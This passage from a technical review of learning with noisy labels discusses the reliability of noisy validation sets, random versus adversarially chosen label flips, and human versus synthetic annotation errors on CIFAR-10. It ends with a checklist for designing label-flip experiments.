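Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) are more optimistic in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*. They prove that under class-conditional noise, a perfect classifier has the highest expected accuracy on noisy labels, provided the model can represent one and the correct label is the most common in every class. They also show that with 1,000 validation labels, there is a 99% probability that a given classifier's measured accuracy exceeds its expected noisy accuracy by at most 4.8 points. They conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable.

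This is too strong at high noise rates. With 40% uniform noise, 4.8 points on noisy labels correspond to 24 points of clean accuracy. The 4.8-point limit is cautious, but even a typical sampling error of 1.5 points corresponds to nearly 8. The limit applies only to one classifier fixed in advance. If a researcher picks the best of 595 settings, as in the search for the BQ loss described earlier, the same reasoning gives a limit of 7.4 points.

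The theorem also doesn't cover the ranking of two imperfect classifiers, which class-conditional noise can reverse. In the earlier example, classifier A scored higher than B despite making more mistakes, because a mistake on a positive lowered the score only a fifth as much as one on a negative. The perfect classifier would have scored higher than both, as Chen and colleagues prove, but a researcher choosing between A and B doesn't have it.

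When label noise depends on the input, a classifier's mistakes on confusing inputs add little to its expected training loss. If annotators mislabel an input more than half the time, repeating their error lowers that loss.

Experiments on image classifiers give mixed results on whether noisy validation labels can be used to select a model. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proposes ending training when accuracy on noisy validation labels starts to fall, and reports that this works under several kinds of noise, including non-uniform noise. But *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) describes a case in which selecting by accuracy on noisy validation labels gives the wrong model. With 40% input-dependent noise in both training and validation labels, one network scored 45.9% on the validation set, although its accuracy on clean labels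 was 69.9%. Another network scored higher on the noisy labels but was less accurate on clean ones.

The difference between the two tasks may explain the disagreement. Early stopping compares one network with itself a few epochs later, so both versions make mostly the same mistakes. Networks trained by different methods can make different kinds of mistakes, and under input-dependent noise these add different amounts to the measured error.

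Many studies avoid the problem by using clean test labels to decide when to stop. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) therefore separates three figures: the best test accuracy in any epoch, the average test accuracy over the last few epochs, and the test accuracy at the epoch with the highest noisy validation accuracy. Someone without clean labels could obtain only the third result.

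### Why random flips say little about an attacker

An experiment with random flips estimates the average damage over all the sets of flips that the random process might produce, but an attacker needs only one set. Every random trial is also a possible attack, so an attacker could do at least as much damage as the worst trial. However, no number of trials puts an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do.

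In the earlier example with four clusters, 26 chosen flips among 1,000 labels were enough to make the hinge loss fail. If 26 labels flip at random instead, the chance that the boundary moves is less than one in a hundred trillion. A researcher could repeat the random experiment a million times and find no errors, even though an attacker who chooses which labels to flip would succeed on the first attempt.

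Averaging over more random draws estimates the average more precisely but doesn't close this gap. Xiao and colleagues accordingly treat random and worst-case label noise as separate problems. Their attacks are approximations, so, like random flips, they only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage they cause. An upper limit on the damage requires a proof. A proof that covers every choice of flips within a budget also covers random flips within that budget.

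### Random flips and human mistakes

Random flips are also an imperfect model of honest mistakes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* measured the difference using new labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, with three workers labeling each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. In a deliberately hard set, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, 40% of the labels were wrong.

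Workers often confused trucks with cars and one animal with another. Their mistakes also varied among images of the same class. To test this, the study sorted the images of each class into five groups by similarity of features and measured how often each wrong label occurred in each group. The rates varied between groups for the human labels but hardly at all for synthetic labels with the same overall confusion rates between classes. The reported p-value, 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶, exaggerates the evidence because it comes from repeated measurements of the same labels, but the difference between the groups is clear.

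The study then trained networks on both kinds of labels and tested them on correct labels. In the table, the accuracies for synthetic labels are the accuracies for human labels plus the published gaps.

| Method | Human, 17% wrong | Synthetic, 17% wrong | Human, 40% wrong | Synthetic, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 85.0% | 91.0% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Loss correction | 86.9% | 91.7% | 79.8% | 86.9% |
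| Co-teaching+ | 89.7% | 90.6% | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| CAL | 90.9% | 91.0% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Divide-Mix | 95.2% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 92.9% |

A network trained with cross-entropy on clean labels reached 92.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell by about two points when 17% of the labels were synthetic mistakes, and by eight when the same share were human mistakes. One likely reason is that people tend to give similar images the same wrong label, which gives the network a consistent pattern to learn. Class-conditional noise scatters the wrong labels among similar images that mostly have correct ones.

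The choice of noise also changes which methods look useful. Co-teaching+, in which two networks select training examples for each other, did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy on synthetic labels but about five points better on human labels. A researcher who tested only synthetic noise would have seen no benefit from the method. Loss correction, which assumes class-conditional noise, helped by only two points on human labels at either rate.

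This doesn't happen in every experiment. On CIFAR-100, the gap for cross-entropy was 1.2 points at 40% noise, and for several methods it was slightly negative. *LARP* (2025) got similar results when it replaced uniform noise with the 17% human labels. But it studies the cost of cleaning a data set once for several learning methods instead of separately for each, so its result doesn't contradict the accuracy gaps above. Neither study compares a hinge loss with a truncated one, so the size of the difference for support vector machines is unknown.

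Some of the human mistakes are also debatable. In CIFAR-100, several photographs show a man holding a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but many annotators chose "man". Counting such answers as errors overstates the annotators' error rate, and clean test labels contain the same ambiguity.

A simulation can come closer to human errors by making difficult examples more likely to flip. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) does this in a study of methods that choose which examples to have labelled. The flip probability depends on an example's distance from the boundary of a separate reference model, a random forest, so the noise doesn't depend on the classifier under test. Uy fixed the analysis plan in advance, ran matched controls, and used 100 random seeds for each data set in the main experiment. Matched controls matter because changing the noise pattern can also change the number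 of wrong labels, which a fair comparison has to hold fixed.

### A checklist for experiments with flipped labels

Few experiments can take every step in the table below, and a modest claim doesn't require all of them. The right-hand column gives the claim that each step makes possible. The steps build on one another, so a wide search for settings helps little if the test labels are wrong.

| Step | Claim it supports |
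|---|---|
| Split the data first, flip only training labels, and test on correct ones | Training on flipped labels changed clean accuracy by the measured amount |
| If only noisy test labels exist, state their noise rate and compare the scores with η + (1 - 2η)a | Under uniform noise, one method is more accurate than another |
| Report every method's accuracy without flips | A lead under noise comes from tolerance, not from a lead that was already there |
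| Search equally widely for every method's settings, including small values of C, which the 2014 experiments left out | The advantage doesn't come from poor settings for the hinge loss |
| Choose settings and stopping times with noisy labels only | Someone without clean labels could expect the same result |
| Include least squares or another convex loss with the same model | The gain comes from the truncated shape, not merely from replacing the hinge loss |
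| Start the solver from several points and report the final objective | A poor result comes from the loss, not from a bad local minimum |
| Draw many sets of flips, give every method the same ones, and report the spread of the differences | The difference is larger than luck would explain |
| Add class-conditional and input-dependent flips, with the same number of uniform flips as a control | Tolerance extends to those patterns of error |
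| Train on labels from real annotators and test on verified ones | Tolerance extends to similar annotators and tasks |
| Choose flips separately against each method, with knowledge of its loss | An attacker can do at least this much damage |
| Prove a bound for every choice of flips within the budget | An attacker can do no more than this much damage, if the assumptions hold |
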